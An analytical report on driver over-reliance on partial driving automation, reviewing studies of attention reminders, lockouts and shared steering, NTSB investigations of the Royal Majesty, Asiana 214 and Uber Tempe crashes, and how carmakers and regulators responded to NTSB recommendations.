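The reminders improved where drivers looked. None of the 16 drivers in the second experiment looked away for more than eight seconds. The rule that triggered the reminders counted both the length of each glance away and the total time spent looking away, much as the NTSB's H-26-4 and H-26-5 propose. This is fairly direct evidence that such a rule improves gaze. However, those drivers had also received fuller instructions than the first group, and a researcher in the back seat triggered the reminders while watching video of the driver's face. A production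 camera may be easier to fool, as the one in the Fords was.

Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers hit the obstacle. The five who crashed in the second experiment had their eyes on the road ahead throughout the last five seconds. In the group that had to hold the wheel, seven of the nine who crashed were holding it beforehand. Most of the drivers who crashed said they had trusted the car or had realised too late that it would not act. One had been about to steer but expected the car to go around the bag. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.8 for those who did not.

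Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers had seen the obstacle but wrongly predicted what the car would do. A monitoring system that checks only gaze cannot detect this error and would have classed many of these drivers as attentive until impact. Adding a check for hands on the wheel does not solve the problem, because a driver can hold the wheel and still expect the car to steer.

Where drivers looked still mattered. In the third experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed had looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the obstacle. The paper's abstract describes all 21 of the drivers who crashed as having their eyes on the obstacle, but inattention probably contributed to some of these crashes.

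The results also call for caution because the drivers rated their trust after the event, when anyone who had just hit a rubbish bag had a motive to say he had relied on the car. The drivers knew they were in a study, with two researchers on board, and some said that hitting the obstacle would probably not have been dangerous. No group met the obstacle while driving manually, so the study cannot show how many people would have hit it without automation.

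*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, compared hands-off Level 2 automation with manual driving. With the automation, participants made their first relevant manoeuvre later and came closer in time to a collision. When driving manually, most of them acted in anticipation of the hazard.

InsideEVs presented a test by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research organisation, as a sign that Level 2 features may instead make drivers more attentive. The outlet reported that researchers attached a large pink teddy bear in a bright yellow jacket to the back of an SUV, which repeatedly passed people driving a Mercedes-Benz with its Level 2 features on or off. If the features did help, they helped drivers notice something odd, which is easier than deciding to act, and many of the drivers who crashed on Volvo's track had also looked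 at the obstacle.

### Four weeks on real roads

Owners use these systems for years, so a test-track session of a few hours shows little about how their behaviour changes with experience. To study those changes, IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent cars to volunteers for a month and filmed them driving.

Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, studied 20 people who drove either a Range Rover Evoque or a Volvo S90. The Volvo had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system meant to be used with hands on the wheel. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they were handling a phone or the car's electronics, or had both hands off the wheel. At first, disengagement differed little or not at all between manual and automated driving. After a month, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip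 as they get used to partial automation*, people using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to be disengaged as at the start. That result came from only ten drivers, and much of the increase was in taking both hands off the wheel, which does not by itself show that they had stopped watching the road.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis with 29 drivers of the same Volvo model, in three groups, between 2016 and 2019. In the second fortnight, drivers were again more likely to be distracted or have their hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist than when driving manually. This behaviour had increased since the first fortnight in the first two groups, while in the third it was common from the start.

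The third group's cars had stronger warnings because Volvo's dealers had updated the software between groups, without any request from the researchers. After the second update, the instruction to steer came with an icon that turned from amber to red and tones that became more urgent. Yet drivers in this group spent about 23% of their highway driving time, with or without automation, on tasks that occupied their eyes and hands, compared with 13% and 12% in the other two groups.

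The trial can't isolate the effect of the stronger warnings, so it doesn't show that they failed. The group had only nine people, and the researchers had recruited them under a different mileage rule and given them training that emphasised the benefits of the automation. The first update had also made the automatic steering cut out less often, which might encourage complacency. The result does suggest that any benefit from the warnings was too small to outweigh these other differences.

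Drivers in these trials chose when to switch the automation on. They may have done so mostly when the road was quiet and they would have relaxed anyway, which could account for part of the gap between automated and manual driving. The researchers in the three-group study also discarded poorly lit video, so its results mostly describe driving in good light, but both BlueCruise crashes happened at night.

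### What drivers learn from reminders

In *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues followed 14 people with no experience of partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car's Autopilot system inferred attention from the force on the steering wheel. If it detected too little force, it showed a message and a flashing light, then added tones, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of automatic steering for the rest of the trip.

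Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 reminders, or about one every 3.2 miles. Only 72 of these went beyond the first, silent stage. The drivers varied widely in how much they used Autopilot and how many reminders they received.

The estimated rate of first-stage reminders rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles between the first and fourth weeks, while the rate of escalated reminders fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Around first-stage reminders, drivers also spent more time looking away from the road and doing things unrelated to driving. By the fourth week, they took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. The researchers infer that drivers had learned the system's timing and used it to fit in short periods of other activity.

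Mueller and colleagues see the fall in escalated reminders as evidence that safeguards can shape behaviour. That is fair, since a long spell of inattention is generally more dangerous than a short one. But the drivers had learned to satisfy the sensor, and doing that is only loosely connected with watching the road. The San Antonio driver's brief glances had a similar effect, whether or not he intended it, because each was enough to reset the alert timer. If a token response is enough to satisfy a safeguard, people will probably give more token responses as they get used to it.

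Autopilot's reminders had two further weaknesses. Among first-stage reminders where the cameras could see the driver's hands, 52% came when at least one hand was already on the wheel, because the sensor registered force, not touch. Drivers may learn to dismiss reminders that seem mistaken. They also stopped about 3% of all reminders by moving the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. The message also appeared on the central screen, and it drew drivers' eyes away from the road. They spent 77% of their time looking at the road before a first-stage reminder but only 56% during it.

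The lockout seems to have been a stronger deterrent. There were 16 lockouts during the month, most of them in the first two weeks and only one in the fourth. But one driver accounted for 12 of them, so the pattern largely reflects one person's behavior. Three of the four drivers who experienced a lockout tried to switch the automation back on during the same trip, which suggests that they had missed or misunderstood the message.

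Regular users of three systems reported similar experiences in a survey that Mueller also led, which IIHS described in *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*. About 40% of those with Autopilot or General Motors' Super Cruise, the two systems with lockouts, said that theirs had at some point switched off during a drive and would not restart. Some had mistaken a temporary suspension for a lockout, so the true figure is lower. According to Mueller and colleagues, many users found ordinary reminders only mildly annoying and lockouts far more unpleasant. This would explain why the Tesla drivers let the first reminder appear but usually responded before the later ones.

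None of the 14 Tesla drivers used Autopilot without reminders, so the study cannot separate the effect of the safeguards from that of growing familiarity with the car. Twelve of the drivers were men. The analysis also covered only the periods around reminders, so it would have included very little data from a driver who daydreamed with a hand on the wheel.

### Giving the driver some of the steering

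A manufacturer can leave drivers something to do instead of repeatedly checking whether they are attentive. In what IIHS calls cooperative steering, drivers can make small adjustments within the lane without switching the automation off. Systems without this feature may switch off when the driver steers, so drivers learn not to steer.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of owners. Those whose cars allowed shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would go hands-free at moments most people find tense. Most owners in both groups believed their car allowed shared steering, so a difference in stated beliefs seems unlikely to explain the result. Steering with the system may have formed a habit, which is how a design measure should work. But people who buy different makes of car may also differ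 in caution, and the survey recorded what they said they would do rather than what they did.

The Volvo trial gives a little evidence about real behaviour, and it is less encouraging. Volvo told Reagan and colleagues that its software updates also let drivers steer more before lane centering became inactive, to keep them involved. The third group, which drove after both updates, was the most distracted of the three. This evidence is also weak because the groups differed in recruitment and training, but it is a reason not to rely on the survey alone.

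Shared steering also has drawbacks. A system that yields to the driver's small corrections cannot keep the car as exactly in the centre of the lane. It also keeps drivers involved only while they are holding the wheel, so it would do little for someone using BlueCruise hands-free. But it might address the problem on Volvo's test track better than a hands-on reminder does. Those drivers only had to hold the wheel, whereas someone who regularly steers is less likely to assume that the car will do all of it. Victor and colleagues suggested further research on shared control for this kind of reason.

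### Warnings, manuals and marketing

Manufacturers rely heavily on the owner's manual to explain what their systems cannot do. According to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO, vice chair Michael Graham objected at the NTSB's meeting on the BlueCruise crashes that some systems struggle to detect stationary vehicles and that manufacturers tell drivers so only in a manual many never read through.

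Getting drivers to read the manual would not be enough. The 60 people who took Volvo's half-hour class heard that the car would not detect objects in the road and watched a video of how to respond. Sixteen still hit the obstacle, most of them within two weeks of the class. Victor and colleagues suggest that half an hour of nearly flawless driving by the car may have overridden what the drivers had learned. Drivers who had only read the manual did somewhat worse than those who took the class and had the same kind of reminder. That difference could easily be chance, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit from the class.

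Research in other fields also casts doubt on instruction. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the review by Parasuraman and Manzey, covers automation bias as well as complacency. Automation bias occurs when people follow a decision aid's wrong advice or miss something because the aid did not point it out. The review concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent this bias in either beginners or experts. The finding concerns decision aids rather than steering, but it gives little reason to expect a warning label to work where a class did not.

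Advertising can also contradict the manual. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy showed the meeting a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat closes her eyes and pretends to conduct a symphony while talking to the children behind her. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, from September 2026, reports that Tesla reposted a testimonial from a man with cerebral palsy and called its Full Self-Driving system "a guardian angel". The system is still Level 2 and needs a driver who can take over.

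Mueller and colleagues list product names and advertising among the reasons some drivers may expect their cars to drive themselves. This is plausible, but examples of bad advertising do not show how much it changes behaviour. Companies should still drop misleading names and images, because false descriptions do not help drivers. The test-track results suggest that much of the problem would remain, since people also form expectations from watching the car perform well.

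Clear information does matter when drivers think the automation is on but it is off, a mistake that attention reminders may miss. Carscoops recounts the crash of Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach and long-time user of Tesla's system, who wrongly assumed it was on and bent down to pick up his phone. His car drifted into oncoming traffic. Reminders that operate only while the automation is on cannot help in that situation, but a clear display of whether it is on might.

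The evidence modestly favours design over instruction for reducing the mistakes drivers make while the system is on. Reminders measurably changed where people looked, and the threat of a lockout probably discouraged long spells of inattention. Instruction had weaker results, even in a class, where conditions were favourable. But no design in these studies reliably made drivers intervene when the car failed to act.

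### Crash rates

Changes in glances and hand position matter only if they affect crashes. The main evidence on crash rates is the 2024 IIHS study of Nissan and BMW cars, which found no fewer crashes with Level 2 systems. According to the NTSB, the study controlled for other factors such as headlight ratings and visibility.

The result undermines the claim that Level 2 has already made these cars safer, but it does not show that Level 2 makes driving more dangerous. The study compared cars that had the feature with cars that lacked it, and owners presumably used it for only some of their driving, so any effect would be diluted. Most Level 2 systems are also meant mainly for limited-access highways, which have the lowest fatal crash rates of any roads, so there is less room for improvement. A small benefit from steadier steering could also have cancelled out a small harm from distraction.

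Crash data support automatic emergency braking much more strongly than they support any of the engagement measures. The NTSB cites several studies in which emergency braking and forward collision warning reduced crashes or made them less severe. Part of H-26-6 would keep emergency braking on during BlueCruise, although this would not have prevented the two crashes that prompted the recommendation.

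The field trials of engagement were far too small to detect a change in crash rates. Fourteen drivers covering 12,161 miles would be unlikely to have even one serious crash, even if they behaved badly. To find out whether better monitoring prevents crashes, researchers would have to compare large numbers of cars with different monitoring systems and know how far each had travelled with the automation on. NHTSA's crash database does not contain that mileage.

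## Recommendations to employers: training, staffing and supervision

Unlike private motorists, ship's officers, airline pilots and paid test drivers have an employer that selects and trains them, decides how many are on duty at once and can check their work. Investigators can therefore ask one company for changes that a carmaker could not impose on its customers. Professionals still over-rely on automation, as they did before the grounding of a cruise ship in 1995, the crash of an airliner in 2013 and the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving test car in 2018. In each case, investigators also found fault with how the employer had trained or supervised its staff.

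### The Royal Majesty, 1995

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995. About 52 minutes later, the cable from its GPS antenna came loose. The ship ran aground near Nantucket Island at 10:25 the following night, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The fault went unnoticed for some 34 hours. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning when it lost the signal, estimating the ship's position from speed and compass heading. These estimates did not account for wind or current, and an east-northeasterly wind and sea slowly pushed the ship off its track. The receiver chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch, and then showed "DR" and "SOL" in small letters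 for the rest of the voyage. It was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. The installer had not used its connection for a louder external alarm.

The autopilot did not react either. Raytheon had programmed its receiver to mark dead-reckoning positions as invalid, but STN Atlas had not programmed its autopilot to read that mark. The autopilot's designers expected a GPS receiver without satellite data to send blank fields or an unchanging position. The autopilot therefore steered by the estimates as if they were satellite positions, and the map on the console looked the same as before.

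This is a case of mode confusion, in which an operator believes that a system is in one mode when it is in another. The NTSB compared it with the crash of an Air Inter Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992. French investigators found that the pilots meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, because the displays for the two modes were almost identical. The Royal Majesty's officers had even less chance of noticing, since they had not touched the controls when the mode changed.

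Most of the ship's position checks relied on the same GPS receiver. The master had his officers plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, using coordinates from the GPS. The autopilot compared the GPS position with its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud alarm if the two differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver had also switched to dead reckoning, using the same compass and speed log, the two estimates agreed however far the ship drifted.

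The officers could check the GPS against Loran-C, an independent navigation system that used radio stations on land. Loran-C gave the ship's true position at the site of the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two at 5 p.m. and 6 p.m. and found a difference of about a mile. This is hard to believe, because the ship was probably more than ten miles off course by then. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

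The officers also explained away what they could see. The chief officer took a radar echo for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, although glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it. The echo probably came from a different buoy, which marked a wreck. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. He did not act when lookouts reported red lights and, later, blue and white water ahead. A depth alarm might have warned him up to 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still at its harbour setting of zero.

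The NTSB thought the officers might have decided they no longer needed a second source because the system had worked well for three and a half years. It also cited a pattern that Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry described in 1980, in which people come to treat a backup warning as their main source of information. The officers waited for the autopilot's alarm instead of reading the receiver. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines crew near Detroit had apparently done the same, relying on a warning system instead of checking the wing flaps, and crashed on take-off.

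The probable cause was the officers' overreliance on the automation, the employer's failure to train them, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. The second officer had learned the system in three weeks on the job, with no exam. He had mostly seen it working normally, so he had little practice in recognising a fault. STN Atlas sold classroom and simulator courses, but Majesty Cruise Line, the ship's owner, had not bought any.

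The NTSB issued 28 new recommendations, four of them to Majesty Cruise Line. It asked the company to:

- give all bridge officers formal training on the system, at the start and at intervals afterwards (M-97-1);
- make sure that they used landmarks, depth soundings and more than one source of position, and told the master when they missed an important buoy (M-97-2);
- review every officer's performance periodically (M-97-3);
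- stop running navigation cables across open deck, where people could trip over them (M-97-4).

The NTSB also asked STN Atlas to make its systems compare readings from independent position receivers and alert the crew to changes in accuracy or mode. It asked Raytheon for alarms that continue until someone silences them. It asked the Coast Guard to propose international standards for training, design and inspection, and to check, when examining foreign passenger ships, that officers used independent means of finding the ship's position.

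### Asiana flight 214, 2013

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 came in too low and too slow at San Francisco and hit the seawall in front of the runway, killing three passengers. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) describes another case of mode confusion, set off by the pilot's own actions.

The plane was too high on the approach, and the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode that he thought would bring it down faster. Instead, the plane started climbing towards the altitude the crew had set in case they had to abandon the landing. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. By design, this put the automatic throttle into a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot put them and does not control speed. He still expected it to keep the plane from flying too slowly. The instructor beside him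 and a third pilot did not notice the change of mode either.

The crew could have caught the error without knowing about HOLD, because their instruments showed the airspeed. The idle thrust levers and the high rate of descent were also signs of trouble. But according to the Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety organisation, the indications that pilots typically use to judge an approach were deceptive, and the crew did not recognise how fast they were losing speed. According to *Asiana 214*, published by the aviation trade publication AIN, a low-speed alert sounded about 11 seconds before impact. Four seconds later, the instructor pushed the throttles forward, just as the control column began to shake in warning of a stall. By then the plane could not climb away in time.

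The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's mismanaged descent, the pilot's "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control", poor monitoring of airspeed and the delay in abandoning the landing. The first contributing factor it listed was the complexity of the automatic systems, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had not described well enough. Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, said that the crew had "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted" (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2014).

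The NTSB (2014) made 27 recommendations, of which 15 went to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), two to Boeing and four to Asiana. The remaining six went to San Francisco and to a working group on aircraft rescue and firefighting. Those on automation covered three areas:

- **Training.** The NTSB wanted Boeing to develop better training on the modes of the automatic throttle, and the FAA to require it. It asked Asiana to reinforce its procedures for changing the automatic controls and calling the changes out, so that the other pilot would know about them. It also asked for closer observation of new instructors, since the instructor on this flight was supervising a trainee captain for the first time.
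- **Manual flying.** It asked Asiana to change its automation policy so that pilots flew by hand more often, both in training and on normal flights.
- **Low-speed alerts.** It asked the FAA to have specialists develop requirements for an alert that takes the plane's situation into account. A warning that leaves ample time at cruising height may come too late just above the ground, with the engines at idle.

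Manual flying addresses a more general weakness than instruction about HOLD does. A pilot who knows how HOLD works may still be surprised by another mode, but one who habitually checks the airspeed can catch the result of almost any throttle error. The recommendation also addresses the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. However, pilots who practice flying by hand on passenger flights have less attention left for other tasks. One accident also cannot show how much practice is enough.

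### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group intended the car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, to do all the driving on fixed routes, unlike a Level 2 car. Because the system was still in development, a paid operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over when necessary. Her job was much like that of a Level 2 driver, except that she did it for a whole shift on the same 11-mile loop.

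At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a car running Uber's automated driving software hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. By the time it recognised the danger, preventing the collision would have taken harder braking than its design allowed. It then did not brake hard even to reduce the force of the impact, because Uber relied on the operator to step in. Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking was off during automated driving.

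Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensor performance, so the real results might have been worse. Still, Uber had removed a safeguard that could well have saved the pedestrian.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact and did not look up until about a second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

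More training would probably not have helped. Uber's course lasted at least three weeks and included a closed track with motorised dummies as pedestrians. It taught operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. This operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in late 2017. Uber also banned phone use and could fire operators for it.

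Uber had also cut the staffing of each car from two people to one. When the operator began training, one person watched the road and the other logged unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both tasks to the person at the wheel, who logged events on a tablet. This allowed Uber to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. The NTSB accepted that the tablet made logging simpler but found that removing the second person increased the demands on the first and took away a safeguard.

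A camera inside each car filmed the operator, but managers seldom watched the recordings. Uber said it made random spot-checks but could not document how often, and it acknowledged that the checks usually followed a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine, so it knew that some operators used their phones despite the threat of dismissal. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

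The staffing change weakened this supervision further, because an operator who worked alone had no colleague in the car to report her violations. Uber encouraged operators to report one another, and managers usually checked the video in response to such a report.

The probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. The NTSB called such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. As with the BlueCruise drivers, it could not show that she would have behaved differently without the automation, although it seems unlikely that she would have followed a television show while steering. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to address complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had no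 safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB also named as contributing factors the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, with drugs in her blood, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

Only one of the six recommendations went to Uber. H-19-52 asked it to finish putting in place a safety management system, a formal way of running safety across a company that airlines already used. The system was to have at least four parts:

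| Part | What it involves | What was missing at Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Setting out methods, procedures and responsibilities | A company safety plan |
| Risk management | Identifying hazards and deciding how to control them | Enough backup for the known limits of the software |
| Safety assurance | Checking continually whether the controls work | Regular review of operators' behaviour |
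| Safety promotion | Training and communication | Consistent communication of safety policies to staff |

The other five recommendations were meant to make outsiders examine such arrangements. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing these systems on public roads, and to judge whether each plan had adequate safeguards, including monitoring of any operators. It asked Arizona to require companies to submit an application with a plan for managing inattentive operators, and to have experts evaluate the application before granting a permit, and it asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same.

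H-19-52 does not say how many operators a car should carry or how often managers should watch the video, although the report criticised Uber on both points. This may be partly because Uber had already brought back the second operator. A company can therefore choose safeguards that suit its work, but it could also formally have all four parts and still check very little. Uber already had a phone ban and cameras. Its main failure was in assurance, because managers did not routinely check whether operators obeyed the ban.

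### How the remedies compare

Only nine of the 61 new recommendations from these three investigations were addressed to employers, so most of the proposed changes depended on someone else. Many of the others would still have affected employers, because they were for regulators to set requirements or for trade bodies to pass on advice. Sending them to regulators and trade bodies makes sense, because a recommendation to one company reaches only that company, and a shipping line cannot rewrite autopilot software.

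The case is clearest for independent cross-checks, provided that the second source does not share the first one's faults. On the Royal Majesty, neither the paper chart nor the autopilot's alarm met this condition. Comparing GPS with Loran-C would have met it, at least once the ship was near the American coast, where Loran-C was accurate. It is better for the equipment to make the comparison than the crew. Company rules already required officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes, and people who expect two instruments to agree are likely to check them carelessly. STN Atlas warned in its own manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a faultless system, and suggested automating the supervision as the next step in development.

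A clear display of modes and faults is necessary, but it may not be enough. The Royal Majesty's GPS receiver showed that it was dead reckoning, and the 777 showed that its automatic throttle was in HOLD, but neither crew noticed. An alarm that someone must silence is harder to miss, but it can lose its effect if it sounds too often. The ship's GPS signal had often dropped out for a few minutes at a time, with the same letters on the display, and the NTSB thought the officers might have learned to ignore them. If an alarm had sounded at every dropout, they could have learned to silence it without looking. Alerts work better if they are rare and come while there is still time to act. The 777's low-speed alert came too late.

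Training helps when people do not understand the system, and manual practice helps when they have lost the skill to do without it. The Asiana crew had both problems, and the Royal Majesty's officers did not understand their system. Neither problem explains the Tempe crash, where the operator knew the system and needed only to look up and brake. Training can also leave out how the system fails, which matters most. The Royal Majesty's second officer had learned the system by watching it work, so formal courses would have helped him mainly by showing him its failures.

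Extra people are useful only if they have a separate job and the others listen to them. The Asiana plane crashed with three pilots in the cockpit. On the Royal Majesty, the second officer disregarded what the lookouts reported. In Uber's original arrangement, the second operator was partly occupied with a laptop and so was not always watching the road. Even so, a colleague in the next seat would have made it much harder for the lone operator in the Uber crash to watch television for 40 minutes. When Uber restored the second operator, it had that person serve as a backup monitor of the road and the system as well as log events.

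Auditing the people who supervise the automation was probably the cheapest remedy available in Tempe, where Uber's cameras were already running. Such audits have to rest on evidence other than what those people report. The Royal Majesty's master was a fairly diligent supervisor who visited the bridge, telephoned often and asked repeatedly about the buoys. But he accepted his officers' answers and confirmed them on the same map display that had misled the officers. Managers need auditing too, because Uber's managers neglected the spot-checks that might have revealed how often operators broke the phone rule.

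We know more from the follow-up about whether companies adopted these remedies than about whether they worked. In August 1995, before finishing its Royal Majesty report, the NTSB issued five urgent recommendations asking industry bodies and others to warn ship operators and encourage them to review their bridge systems. It closed all five as acceptable, which shows that the recipients passed on the warning or did something equivalent, but not that operators changed their ships. STN Atlas made a more concrete change. It took steps to update its software and to keep receivers capable of dead reckoning out of its navigation systems, which removes the particular fault that misled the Royal Majesty's autopilot.

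Uber made the most extensive changes. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it had two operators in each car, a separate safety department and a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. It now left Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber also reran the Tempe crash in a simulation with its newer software, which braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian. The simulation did not test whether operators had become more attentive.

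The NTSB said only that the new staffing and monitoring "begins to address" the failures of oversight. In November 2019, Uber was still testing on a single one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, too little driving to show whether the measures prevented crashes. Uber expected the full safety management system to take four or five years, but in December 2020 agreed to sell its self-driving unit.

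## What companies and regulators did with the recommendations

No American rule limits where partial automation can run or requires better monitoring of drivers, nine years after the NTSB first asked for both. Five of the six carmakers that received those requests in 2017 replied with plans. Tesla, the sixth, had still not formally replied four years later, and NHTSA turned down two of the main requests it received. The bigger changes came mainly from European regulation and a defect investigation that ended in the recall of about two million Teslas.

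### Grades and outcomes

The first requests followed the Williston crash. The NTSB wrote to Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo, which all had Level 2 cars at the time. In H-17-41, it asked them for a system-based safeguard, a limit that the car itself enforces, to keep the automation within its operating domain. In H-17-42, it asked for a more effective way of checking that the driver was engaged.

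The table gives the latest known grade for the main recommendations. Most of the grades come from the NTSB's BlueCruise report. "No closure listed" means that the NTSB's online list of its automation recommendations doesn't show the recommendation as closed.

| Recommendation | Recipient | Latest known grade | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-17-38 (2017): verify that carmakers limit use to the operating domain | NHTSA | No closure listed | NHTSA declined in June 2020 |
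| H-17-41 (2017): limit use to the operating domain | Six carmakers | Open, Unacceptable Response for Tesla (2020) | Five replied with plans; Tesla had not formally replied by October 2021 |
| H-17-42 (2017): monitor engagement better | The same six | Open, Acceptable Response for five and Open, Unacceptable Response for one (March 2026) | No carmaker has finished to the NTSB's satisfaction |
| H-17-37, -39, -40 (2017): define, record and report automation data | Department of Transportation and NHTSA | Closed, Unacceptable Action/Superseded (March 2026) | H-26-3 took their place |
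| H-19-47, -48 (2019): require and assess safety plans for test vehicles | NHTSA | No closure listed | NHTSA put off a decision in March 2020 |
| H-19-52 (2019): complete a safety management system | Uber | Closed (April 2024) | Uber had agreed to sell the unit in 2020 |
| H-20-2 (2020): evaluate Autopilot for defects | NHTSA | No closure listed | NHTSA declined in June 2020 but opened an investigation in August 2021; recall in December 2023 |
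| H-20-3, -4 (2020): develop and then require a driver-monitoring standard | NHTSA | Closed, Acceptable Action/Superseded (March 2026) | Research, but no standard |
| H-20-7 (2020): work with NHTSA on that standard | SAE International | Closed, Unacceptable Action/No Response Received (March 2026) | No reply |
| H-26-3 (2026): record Level 2 data | NHTSA | Open, Unacceptable Response (on issue) | No public reply known |
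| H-26-1, -2, -4, -5, -6 (2026) | Department of Transportation, NHTSA and Ford | Open, Await Response (on issue) | No public reply known |

The NTSB did not name the carmaker with the unacceptable grade for H-17-42, but it is very probably Tesla. ISHN, a workplace-safety magazine, reported that the NTSB downgraded Tesla to "unacceptable" on both H-17-41 and H-17-42 in 2020. The other five carmakers have acceptable plans, but the NTSB has not closed the recommendation for any of them more than eight years after issuing it.

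The current status of H-17-41 is less certain. The NTSB's 2026 report mentions the recommendation but doesn't give its status. The online list gives a closing date for a companion recommendation, H-17-43, but not for H-17-41. This is only weak evidence that H-17-41 is still open, because the list also lacks closing dates for recommendations that the NTSB closed in March 2026.

The NTSB closed H-20-3 and H-20-4 as acceptable, although NHTSA had produced neither a standard for driver monitoring nor a requirement for it. It did so because NHTSA's research was continuing and H-26-4 would replace both recommendations. Counting the two closures as successes would therefore overstate the results. SAE International got the opposite grade for the same missing standard. In 2020 NHTSA had told the NTSB that two SAE committees were looking at driver monitoring, but by July 2025 it was telling NTSB staff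 that SAE had shown a lack of interest and that NHTSA could write a standard alone.

### Tesla's silence

On 25 October 2021 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, asking him to act on recommendations H-17-41 and H-17-42. Both were issued on 28 September 2017, according to her letter as quoted in Jalopnik's *Are The Feds Actually Thinking About Regulating Tesla?* IndustryWeek reported that she told Musk Tesla was the only one of the six carmakers that had not officially responded. Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate* reported that she also objected to Tesla letting customers test its "Full Self-Driving" software on public roads before it had fixed "the very design shortcomings" behind three fatal crashes.

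One of those crashes, at Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, was nearly a repeat of Williston. In both, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a semitrailer crossing the highway, and the Tesla's driver died. The Delray Beach crash happened almost three years after Williston and about 17 months after the NTSB had asked for limits on where the system could run. The NTSB found that the probable cause included the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's overreliance on Autopilot. The contributing factors included Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking that carmakers applied such limits.

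Tesla changed its cars in these years. NHTSA's record of its first Autopilot inquiry, PE16-007, describes a "strike out" feature that shut off Autopilot for the rest of the drive if the driver ignored its warnings. In June 2018, Tesla added an immediate alert for drivers with no hands on the wheel when the car detected unusual lane lines, or detected no lane and had no vehicle to follow. Both changes relate to H-17-42, but neither restricted the roads on which Autopilot would run.

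Tesla said, according to Transport Topics, that its systems cannot drive themselves and that drivers should always pay attention and be ready to act. On that view, choosing a suitable road is the driver's job, and by following H-17-41, the company would take over a decision that belongs to the customer.

No law required Tesla to reply to the NTSB, which makes its correspondence public. In its 2026 letter to Ford, the NTSB warned that it would treat a reply marked confidential as no reply. In the same week as Homendy's letter, NHTSA disclosed that Tesla wanted its entire answer to a defect inquiry kept confidential. A wish to keep its information private would have given Tesla a reason not to reply to the NTSB, though it may not have been the actual reason.

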